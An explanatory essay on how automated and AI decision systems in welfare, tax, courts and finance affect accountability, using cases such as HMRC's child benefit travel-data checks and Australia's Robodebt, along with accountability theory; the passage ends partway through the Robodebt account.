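# How AI in government and finance affects decisions, accountability and institutional fragility

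## How institutions use automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, payment, trade or shipment, or supplies the score or recommendation that the decision is based on. Tax offices use them to choose which returns to examine, welfare agencies to calculate entitlements, banks to grant loans and block suspicious card payments, and retailers to reorder stock. Many are old and simple programs that apply rules written by a programmer. Others use artificial intelligence (AI), a term that covers everything from a small statistical model to a chatbot.

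Institutions use automated decision systems because software can go through more records than any office of clerks, and each additional decision costs almost nothing. The concern is that nobody in the institution will be able to explain, answer for or undo some decisions, and that a single mistake will affect thousands of people, or a whole market, at once. How far these benefits and concerns apply depends on details that the term "AI" tends to obscure, especially which part of a decision the software handles and whether anyone wrote the logic it follows.

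### From data to review

Most institutional decisions pass through five stages: data, a forecast or score, the decision, its execution, and review. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman works part-time and receives £600 a month from a means-tested benefit, which shrinks as her earnings rise. Her employer's payroll breaks down in March, so she receives her March and April wages together in April.

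The welfare agency gets accurate data from the tax office. Two wage payments did reach her account in April, but the data don't include the reason for them.

Software then compares April with the months before and produces a score of 0.8, the estimated probability that the agency is overpaying her. The estimate could be wrong, and nothing has happened to her yet.

Based on the estimate, the agency decides to cut her benefit to £150 and claim back £450 for the month already paid. How sure the agency must be before it cuts is a policy choice that no data can settle, even when the threshold is stored in a settings file. She loses the money if the agency acts on every score above 0.7, but keeps it if the agency waits for 0.9.

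The agency then executes the decision. The payment run sends £150, the debt goes onto her file, and a month later the agency passes the debt to a collection firm, which spreads the mistake to records that the agency does not control.

The last step is review, which happens if she appeals or an internal check happens to select her file. An official who sees the payslips can then restore the £600. But to appeal, she has to know that a decision was made, and she has to get by in the meantime. Correcting the benefit also does not stop the debt collection unless someone thinks to cancel it.

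A bank's trading desk has the same chain (market data, a price forecast, an order, settlement and a review after the trade), and so does a warehouse that reorders stock. The welfare case unfolds over weeks, but a trading system can go from data to execution in a fraction of a second, so a person could plausibly step in only at the review.

### Degrees of automation

An institution can automate any of these links and leave the rest to people. At the decision itself, four arrangements are common.

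| Arrangement | In the benefit case | If no official does anything |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A caseworker sees the score and the file, and decides | The benefit stays at £600 |
| Default recommendation | The software fills in £150; a caseworker can change it before the payment run | The benefit falls to £150 |
| Automatic decision with later review | The software makes the cut; officials look at appeals and a sample of cases afterwards | The benefit falls, and stays down unless someone picks up the case |
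| Fully automatic decision | The software makes the cut, with no arrangement for an official to look at it | The benefit falls and stays down |

Decision support and default recommendations may use identical software. With decision support, an official has to make the decision, whereas a default stands unless the official acts to change it. A caseworker with eighty files to clear by evening will let most defaults stand, and the agency can still report that a human was involved in every case.

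An automated system counts as decision support only if the person using it has the power to decide differently. That power was the point of dispute over Australia's aged-care assessment tool.

### Kinds of system

A label such as "decision support" is imprecise, since the support might be a single number or several paragraphs of text. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts government software by how it works. It separates two systems only where the technical difference changes what an official, a citizen or an auditor can do.

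Fixed-rule systems, also called hand-coded systems, apply conditions that a person wrote, such as reducing a benefit by a set amount if monthly earnings exceed a given sum. Florida, Texas and California use them to determine eligibility for public benefits, and these systems' failures typically came from wrongly coded rules. Whether such systems count as AI is contested. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and notes that some people would exclude rule-based software.

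Statistical models learn their rules from past cases. The agency collects old files, marks which of them turned out to be overpayments, and runs a procedure that adjusts the model until its scores fit the outcomes. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

where each $x$ is a fact about the case, such as last month's earnings, and each $b$ is a weight that the procedure found. An expert can read the weights and see what pushes the score up. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model of this sort to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. A deep neural network, by contrast, spreads its logic over so many weights that reading them tells even an expert very little, and auditors have to test it from outside, by changing the inputs and watching the results. Amazon's abandoned résumé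 screener shows the difficulty, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out. The company built it from ten years of applications, and it marked down candidates who mentioned women's colleges, yet there was no single rule that an auditor could have found and struck out.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, get general training on huge amounts of text, usually from an outside company, before an institution uses them for its own tasks. In the benefit case, a model might summarise the woman's file or draft the letter to her. Because the supplier did the training, the institution may rely on the supplier's general test results instead of running its own tests. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to help business owners with regulations, wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

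An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps and can act on other systems, for instance by placing orders or changing records. In the woman's case, an agent could fetch the payroll data, write to the employer, recalculate the benefit, change the payment and send the letter. Agents are still rare in public administration. Estonia's Bürokratt, which began as a hand-coded chatbot, is becoming an agent that queries state databases by itself. Agents make it harder to identify when a decision was made. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that checking results afterwards is no longer enough, and that someone has to be able to watch and interrupt the work while it is going on.

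### What carries over from fixed rules, and what machine learning adds

Several of the best-documented failures of automated decisions did not involve machine learning, including Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. These cases still hold lessons for AI, because much of the damage came from features that all automated systems share, not just from bad rules.

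Automated systems can spread an error further and faster than a caseworker can. A caseworker who misreads a late payday harms one claimant, but a system with the same fault harms everyone whose employer paid late that month, and the notices can all go out overnight, before the first complaint comes in. Automation also takes discretion away from the staff who deal with claimants. The clerk who would have rung the employer no longer handles the case, or has no field on the screen for what the employer said. The discretion has moved to the people who design the software, a change that scholars of public administration describe as a shift from street-level to system-level bureaucracy. These designers never meet the claimant. They may write a rule that looks neutral, such as one that refuses a benefit after six months without work, and not notice that it shuts out women who have been on maternity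 leave.

The analogy has limits, which people often overstep. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 influential papers on AI in government and found that 31% were motivated by one kind of system but studied another, while 41% drew broader conclusions than the system in question could support. A scheme that fails because of one legible but wrong formula is good evidence about scale and missing discretion, but no evidence about opacity.

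Machine learning makes automated decisions harder to explain. When a fixed rule cuts a claimant's benefit, an investigator can find the line, its date and the official who approved it. When a learned model cuts the benefit, the investigator can find out who chose the training data and who signed the contract, but nobody chose how much weight the model should give to, for example, two wage payments in one month. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that administrators can trace a strange result from an ordinary database query step by step, while an AI system's reasons for suggesting that a benefit be denied may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

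This is a matter of degree. Thousands of interlocking hand-written rules can also be impossible to understand, and a small regression may be easier to read than a large rulebook. Language models will produce a fluent explanation on request, but it may not reflect what drove the output. But a model with enough past cases might detect a pattern nobody at the agency had thought of, such as that a doubled payday usually precedes a normal month, and correctly leave the woman's benefit alone where a cruder rule would have cut it.

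### Four properties of a decision

Accountability means that someone must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. In the benefit case, it exists if an official or the agency must explain to a tribunal why the £600 became £150, and faces consequences if the explanation is poor.

Auditability is the degree to which an independent party can establish how a system reached its results and whether they were correct and lawful. An auditor would need the data, the threshold and the model version in use on the day of the decision.

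Reversibility is the degree to which people can stop or correct a decision and undo its effects, and how quickly and cheaply they can do so. Repaying £450 within a week is cheap, but if the woman has lost her flat by then, the repayment undoes very little of the harm.

An institution or market is fragile if a moderate error or shock tends to do it disproportionate damage. For example, if a payroll failure hits a supermarket chain with 50,000 staff, a benefits agency may cut thousands of people's benefits in one night and then have far too few staff to hear the appeals.

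### How widely institutions use AI in 2026

AI is now nearly everywhere in finance and common in large governments, but most of the uses counted in surveys do not involve making decisions. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their latest survey on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, about 80% use agents for decision support, 46% let them act within preset rules, and 22% give them conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expect agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

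The survey's percentages, including that 2%, are shares of firms, not of decisions, so a bank with one coding assistant counts as much as a bank with hundreds of systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the percentages describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. Ten respondents account for 62% of the AI systems that firms rate as highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Older kinds of model that are not agents also make decisions, as when a fraud filter blocks a card payment. In the previous British survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024).

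In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 81% of financial firms worldwide are adopting AI at some level, mostly for internal work such as process automation and programming. Fraud detection (57%) and credit risk modelling (54%) are closer to decisions about customers. Of the firms, 29% are piloting agents and 23% have moved beyond pilots. In Hong Kong, 30% of the institutions that the securities regulator surveyed in July and August use agents and 25% are piloting them, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. These figures probably differ from the British 80% partly because of which firms were chosen and how loosely people use the word "agent".

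The United States has the fullest public count of government AI use. Brookings found that 41 federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, and that nearly 60% of those whose stage is known were pilots or had not yet started. The total excludes the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of the growth comes from how agencies report their uses; NASA's count, for example, rose from 18 to 425 without any major change in what the agency does. Much of the rest is office assistance, and more than three quarters of the largest agencies have each given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

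Only 445 of the American uses, about 12%, carry the label "high-impact", which applies where AI is the "principal basis" for an outcome. In the case of the caseworker who lets the default of £150 stand, an agency could argue that she made the decision and the model merely informed it, so the system would not get the label. Agencies placed 110 uses in a class for systems that looked high-impact but, on their own assessment, were not, and many gave "principal basis" as the reason. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that she finds the definition "extremely narrow". The figure of 445 is therefore better read as a minimum. According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation lack some of the required information on how the agency manages their risks.

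Comparable figures for other governments are older. The OECD found in its 2023 index that 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal processes and 33% had used it to improve the design and delivery of policy. Some governments now want to go much further. The United Arab Emirates, for example, plans to use AI agents across the state. Financial supervisors have adopted AI more slowly than the industry. Of the 130 central banks and regulators surveyed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 48% were still exploring AI or not using it at all.

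## Better analysis and its limits

The case for AI in institutional decisions begins with the weaknesses of human decision-makers. A caseworker can remember a few hundred files at most, and may treat two nearly identical claims differently because one arrived on a busy day. A statistical model gives the same facts the same score every time. It can also learn from far more cases, flag a suspicious claim before it is paid, and update a forecast as soon as new figures arrive. Many decisions depend on estimates, and in a tax authority or a court system even slightly better estimates affect a great many people.

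The argument works best for decisions that depend on predicting an outcome rather than knowing what causes it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues illustrated the difference in 2015 with two examples about rain. A farmer deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dances cause rain, while a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is. Machine learning is good at the commuter's kind of problem, so it should help most where an institution already knows what it would do with an accurate prediction.

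### Predicting better than judges

When an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, the law requires the judge to base the decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used a machine-learning model to make that prediction from past cases and simulated a policy based on it. In the simulation, the policy could cut crime by up to 24.8% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jail population by 42.0% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the policy could also significantly lower the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. A national dataset gave similar results.

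Researchers can see only what released defendants did. Suppose a judge jails a man whose file looks harmless because he made threats in the courtroom. The model, which uses only the file, would recommend releasing him. Researchers might then overrate the model by assuming that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. Banks have the same problem, since they learn whether their borrowers repay but not whether the applicants they refused would have.

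Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by relying on the way courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers know what all of the lenient judge's 90 did after release. They can let the model pick ten of them to jail, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80, without guessing what a jailed person would have done. But researchers learn less this way about defendants whom even lenient judges jail, and any large change in who goes to jail would release some of them.

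The study also suggests why the model did better. When the researchers predicted the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, they found that judges appeared to be swayed by details with no bearing on the risk. This is good evidence for the consistency argument. But the main results come from a simulation in which the model's ranking determines the decisions, whereas in most real courts a judge would see the score and might use it badly.

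The result does not carry over to every risk score. American courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 undisclosed variables, for over a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, its predictions are no more accurate than those of poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

### Reported gains in public finance

Finance ministries mostly use AI for less dramatic work. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* gives several examples with numbers but no independent check, so they are best treated as the agencies' own claims.

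The clearest gain is in Brazil, where the National Treasury uses neural networks to sort local governments' spending into standard international categories. The job used to take 1,000 hours of staff time and now takes 8, with accuracy above 97%. The task suits automation because each item has a correct category that officials can check, and a misfiled item does not deprive anyone of their income.

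France's tax agency has a model that predicts which municipalities will get into financial trouble. In a 2022 experiment with 2,500 municipalities, it flagged about 40% as facing difficulties. The agency's previous algorithm had not flagged around 17% of these, or roughly 170 municipalities. These figures don't show how many of the 170 were really in trouble, but a false alarm does little harm because the agency's first response is to offer advice.

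Sweden's financial management authority has a GDP forecasting model that outperforms the official forecasts from before the pandemic. The model also shows how much each variable contributed, which helps with a problem the OECD notes: the AI systems with the best forecasts tend to be opaque, and some governments have preferred simpler ones for that reason. But the model was compared with forecasts from calmer years. Outperforming official forecasts in a crisis, when a finance ministry needs them most, would be stronger evidence.

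South Korea's dBrain+ is the most ambitious of these systems. Since 2022 it has connected 63 systems at 46 institutions, including the tax service and the central bank, and it analyses their data in real time for signs of financial risk. The OECD credits it with better budget execution and faster reporting but gives no figures for either.

Large totals can mislead in a similar way. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the head of the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), told MPs that AI is embedded in the tools HMRC uses to spot compliance risks. He also reported a record yield of about £48 billion for the previous year. That figure covers far more than the work of those tools, so it does not measure what AI added.

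### Rare cases and false alarms

HMRC also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Most of them do not have to confirm that they are still eligible until the child turns 16, so a family can emigrate and keep receiving payments for years. To find such families, HMRC recently had the Home Office compare claimants' details with airline passenger data and return the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

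HMRC used a fixed rule to match data. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, treats the case as a failure of AI, but the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes only data matching. HMRC also told the auditors that its staff made the decisions to suspend and end payments. The case is still useful because the arithmetic of false alarms is the same for a simple match as for a neural network.

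HMRC first ran a pilot on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. It investigated 4,183 matches and found 2,245 ineligible claimants, or 54%. The other 1,938 either proved their eligibility or had payroll records showing they were still working in Britain. Nearly half of the flags were therefore wrong, even though the check wrongly flagged only about 1% of the roughly 198,000 claimants in the sample whom HMRC did not find ineligible.

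The reason is the base rate, meaning how common the thing being looked for is in the whole group. If $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of ineligible claimants that the check catches, and $f$ the share of eligible claimants that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

In the pilot, correct flags ($bs$) made up 1.12% of the sample and false alarms ($(1-b)f$) made up 0.97%, so 54% of flags were correct. If only half as many claimants had emigrated, the check would distinguish the two groups equally well, but correct flags would fall to 0.56% of the sample while false alarms stayed almost the same, and only 37% of flags would be correct. Fraud is rare in most large programmes, so an agency with an excellent detection system can still send most of its letters to innocent people.

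A simple second check helps a lot. In the pilot, experienced staff looked at payroll records before contacting anyone and dropped 527 of the matches, which raised the share of ineligible claimants among those HMRC contacted to 61%.

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it removed this check. The experienced staff were not available, and managers thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The matching also went back five years instead of one, a change HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. Passenger data include trips that people booked but never took. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family that came under suspicion after their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

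It became unclear how often the flags were right. In January 2026, PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that HMRC had by then restored payments to 17,048 claimants, found 1,109 non-compliant, and still had about 5,600 cases open. On those figures, only 6% of the resolved flags were right.

That 6% was far too low. HMRC had made recording errors, and its count included cases that it had assessed but never opened, according to a summary of its March letter to MPs in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The order in which cases closed also mattered. Eligible families had good reason to reply quickly, whereas people who had left the country often did not reply, so their cases stayed open for months. The corrected figures from Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, show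 how much the percentage depended on the date.

| End of month | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% | 20,800 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

Even the 39% is an imperfect measure of accuracy. HMRC ended payments to people who did not respond, and some of them may have been eligible parents who missed the letter or gave up on replying. Some ineligible claimants probably kept their payments too, because HMRC began to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

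The result was much worse than average in Northern Ireland, where HMRC opened 826 enquiries and 744 of the claimants were eligible. Many people there fly out of a local airport, return through Dublin and cross the land border, so no airline records their return to the UK. A large pilot did not reveal the problem. An HMRC director told MPs that it had probably covered only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, PublicTechnology reported.

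### Prediction, decision and benefit

An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision, because the quality of the decision also depends on what the institution does with the prediction and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Even a decision that serves the institution's aims may leave the people affected worse off. Discussions of AI often treat accurate predictions, good decisions and benefits to the people affected as one thing.

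Take the decision to suspend a payment. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged family is ineligible, $B$ the value of stopping a payment that should stop, and $H$ the harm of stopping one that should continue. Suspending is worthwhile if $pB > (1-p)H$, which is the same as

$$p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If a wrongful suspension does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agency should be more than 75% sure before it acts. If a wrongful suspension does close to no harm, almost any suspicion is enough to justify acting.

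In its assessment before the rollout, HMRC expected eligible families to face only a "small additional administrational burden". Instead, families lost income without warning, and those who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which HMRC believes was most of the claimants, received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. A more accurate match would have reduced the number of families affected, but it would not have corrected HMRC's assumption that suspending their payments would do little harm.

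When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it began giving families a month to respond before suspending payments. That would be an improvement even if the matching had stayed the same. The matching is probably better too, since HMRC has restored the payroll check and added ferry and rail journeys. By Marks's account, almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible. But HMRC had opened almost 4,100 cases, and the first rollout is a good reason to distrust a percentage based on those that close first.

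People can also be better off when accuracy falls. Letting claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone lowered the standard of evidence, so some ineligible people probably kept their benefit, but eligible families could get their payments back much more easily. Whether that was a good trade depends on $B$ and $H$.

A more accurate prediction can likewise make a decision worse if it predicts the wrong thing. If a bail model were better than judges at predicting offences overall but worse at predicting violent ones, a court that cares mainly about violence would make worse decisions by following it. Kleinberg and colleagues took this objection seriously, and it makes their results for violent crime and racial disparities as important as their overall result. *Judging facts, judging norms* questions more broadly whether a system built to predict facts is suitable for supporting a normative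 judgement. No estimate can settle how much risk justifies jailing a person who has not been convicted, just as none could settle where the welfare agency should set its cut-off score.

A lender's interests can diverge from its customers' even when its model predicts the right thing. A bank that gets better at predicting default will lose less money. Some of the applicants it newly refuses will have escaped a debt they couldn't repay, while others will have lost a loan that would have helped them despite the risk, and the bank's default rate doesn't show how many are in each group.

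The accounts of the child benefit scheme have a similar gap, because they leave out the weeks that eligible families went without money and the hours they spent gathering bank statements. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had first assumed for the year, and Marks now expects the longer-term savings to be lower than planned. Based on the pilot, HMRC also projected a return of £14 for every £1 spent. That return compares the fraud and error prevented with what the government spends on preventing it. Compensation hardly affects the calculation, since by April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in total, to 51 people.

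### Comparing systems with people

Defenders of automated systems reply that critics compare these systems with perfection, when the real alternative is a human official who is also inconsistent and hard to understand. This is a good argument. Nobody can directly inspect how a judge reaches a decision, and the judge's written reasons may leave out what actually influenced it. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* proposes to test for this in asylum courts by measuring how well rulings can be predicted before the judge has heard the case. If the predictions are accurate, the hearing may have little effect on the ruling.

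HMRC could make a similar reply. Its other child benefit checks find fraud or error in about 50% of enquiries, and its older checks on tax credits did so in about 40%, so 39% is low but not far out of line. The department also argued that the alternative was to make every claimant reconfirm their eligibility from time to time, which would bother millions of families instead of fewer than 1% of them. I would give that argument more weight if HMRC had done no more than ask the flagged families for information.

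 Instead, it stopped their money first.

Comparing algorithmic and human decisions fairly requires measuring both on the same cases, including cases that neither normally sees again. HMRC knows how many flagged families were eligible, but to learn how many emigrants the match misses, it would have to investigate a random sample of families that the match did not flag. The comparison also has to count both kinds of mistake, separately for different groups, because an overall accuracy figure would have hidden what happened in Northern Ireland. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, a survey experiment, described human and algorithmic decision-makers by how many defendants commit crimes after a mistaken release and how often low-risk white and minority defendants are mistakenly jailed.

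The comparison should also include how long it takes to correct a mistake. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office the average time eligible families had waited for their payments to resume, because it had designed its performance measures around catching ineligible claims.

Finally, outperforming the existing officials is a weak test of a system if a better version of it is available. When HMRC belatedly ran a simplified payroll check on the suspended claims, it restored 5,327 payments. If it had run that check first, those families would have kept receiving their money, and about half of the remaining enquiries would have been about people who were ineligible.

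## What accountability requires and what automation does to it

When HMRC's child benefit checks went wrong, its officials had to explain to MPs why eligible families had lost money. Giving such an explanation is part of accountability. In a 2007 article, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

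An accountability relationship is incomplete if any element is missing. An agency that publishes an annual report has explained itself, but if nobody can question it about the report, it is only being transparent. A tribunal can question an official and condemn what she did, but still change nothing if her agency is free to continue as before. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a forum that hears a good explanation and lets the official off has still held her to account.

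Accountability is often confused with causation, blame and legal liability. A broken payroll system helped cause the loss when a woman's late wages cost her £450 of benefit, but her employer owes the tribunal no explanation. Blame belongs to someone who did wrong, such as a manager who knew that double paydays confused the software and ignored it. Legal liability falls on whoever the law makes pay, which may be the agency even if all its staff were careful. Accountability can exist without any of the three. For example, a new head of the agency may have to answer for a formula that somebody else approved ten years ago.

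### How responsibility gets lost

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. He preferred to ask what each official contributed and whether that official had a good excuse, such as ignorance that was not due to carelessness. He rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because that ignores what the person knew, and holding the whole organisation responsible, because that excuses each member.

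Software adds to the number of people who share responsibility for a decision, because many people write, supply and install it. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, listed this as the first of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three are that programmers treat bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault, clerks blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for the damage they do. Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs harder to assess, because a model that gives someone an absurd score may be working as it was trained to.

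Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the Air France plane that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected, and public attention focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand. In an office, the operator is the caseworker with eighty files who accepted the system's default. Australia's aged-care department has similarly blamed its assessors for disputed results.

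In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, uses the term "accountability sink" for a procedure that prevents the people affected by a decision from questioning anyone responsible for it, so nobody gets the blame. An airline passenger who loses her seat can complain to the gate attendant, who cannot change the decision, but not to the manager who set the policy. Because the manager never hears from her, the airline doesn't learn that the policy is bad.

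Procedures of this kind can be useful, because fixed rules protect clerks from bribes and keep claimants' cases from depending on a clerk's mood. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes such rules as part of a bargain in public service, in which officials give up discretion and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. The bargain is fair to the public only if someone higher up answers for the rules and is in turn accountable to elected politicians.

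### The responsibility-gap argument

On all these accounts, someone is responsible but hard to find or reach. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn cause harms for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could know the relevant facts and control what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so its makers and users cannot predict or control everything it does.
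3. They are therefore not responsible for harm that results from what the machine has learned.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Some harms therefore have no responsible party, though it seems that someone should answer for them.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept the gap.

Suppose a benefits agency's model has learned to treat two wage payments in one month as a sign of fraud. Nobody chose that rule or knew about it. But the agency was less helpless than premise 2 implies. Most models that institutions use stop learning before they go into service, so staff can test the version that will make the decisions and estimate how many mistakes it will make, even if they can't foresee each one. HMRC's managers could not have named the families that their travel match would wrongly flag, but they knew from their own pilot that nearly half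 of the matches were wrong. That knowledge was enough to make them responsible for what they did with the flags.

Deborah Johnson, another philosopher of technology, made a similar objection in 2015. She argued that whether a gap opens depends on what people choose to build and the practices they set up around it. If designers can't predict what a system will do, they can decline to release it. The law has long held owners of dangerous animals responsible for the harm they do, even though nobody can predict exactly when a dog will bite.

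A defender of Matthias can answer that this makes people responsible for using the system, which may have been reasonable. An agency could test a model thoroughly, watch it closely, and still harm one claimant through a combination of facts that no sensible person would have thought to test. Nobody deserves blame for that. I think this answer is correct, but the gap it leaves is much smaller than the one Matthias described. Premise 1 sets a condition for blame that Bovens's definition doesn't include, so the head of the agency can still describe the tests, face questions about them, pay compensation and change the model. But she may be unable to explain why the model treated this claimant as it did. Machine learning threatens the duty to explain more directly than it threatens Bovens's other elements.

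The other main objection is that institutions can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for structures in which responsibility gets lost, and argue that these result from design decisions about the technology and the institution. They want clear human lines of accountability, staff who can verify that a system is working, and no AI where it would weaken a bureaucracy's legitimacy or its long-term stewardship. The lines have to end in people because penalties only work on those who mind them, and software, unlike an official, has no rank or pay to lose.

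Schmitz and Bryson also warn that believing AI is always opaque can be self-fulfilling, since an agency that expects no records may buy a system that keeps none. Naming a responsible person, as some statutes now do, is easy, but if that person lacks the time, information or power to stop the system, the institution has deliberately built a moral crumple zone. The requirement that staff can verify the system guards against this, but it is hard to meet when the system is a general-purpose model from an outside supplier.

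Robodebt is a good test of this second objection because its software did not learn from data, its formula was predictable, and rules on who was accountable for it already existed.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt ran at Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, from about July 2015 to November 2019. Software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain. Anyone who didn't provide enough information then owed a debt.

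Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, and then loses his job. From January to June he claims a benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging spreads his A$26,000 across the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight for which he claimed.

Let $b(y)$ be the benefit due to someone with fortnightly income $y$. If a person reported everything correctly, the false debt is

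$$D = \sum_{t \in B} \left[\, b(y_t) - b(\bar{y}) \,\right]$$

where $B$ is the set of fortnights on benefit, $y_t$ is the person's real income in each, and $\bar{y}$ is the average. Take a simplified benefit of A$550 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With no income the man is due A$550, but with A$1,000 he would be due only A$100. The false debt is A$450 for each fortnight, or A$5,850 over the half year.

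The error disappears for people with steady earnings, whose $y_t$ always equals $\bar{y}$, but many benefit claimants' earnings vary. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later royal commission, singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, The Conversation). Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but the commission found that they did so rarely and usually by agreement, according to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers. Robodebt made averaging routine and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing.

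Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million of this, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Beach also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

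### Who knew what

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, asked its lawyers about the idea. They replied that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services told ministers in a proposal that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the proposal on 20 February.

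By 3 March, a version for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Beach quotes passages from the royal commission's report that contain an unusually clear example of many hands. Officials at Social Services knew the legal objection but thought the other department had given up averaging. Morrison knew the plan still involved averaging, but the new document contained no legal objection. Either side could have discovered the problem by asking the other. The commission held that Morrison had a duty to ask why the objection had disappeared, and that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking.

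Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, contributed to the confusion. He intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Thompson's test distinguishes the official who caused the ignorance from those who relied on what he told them.

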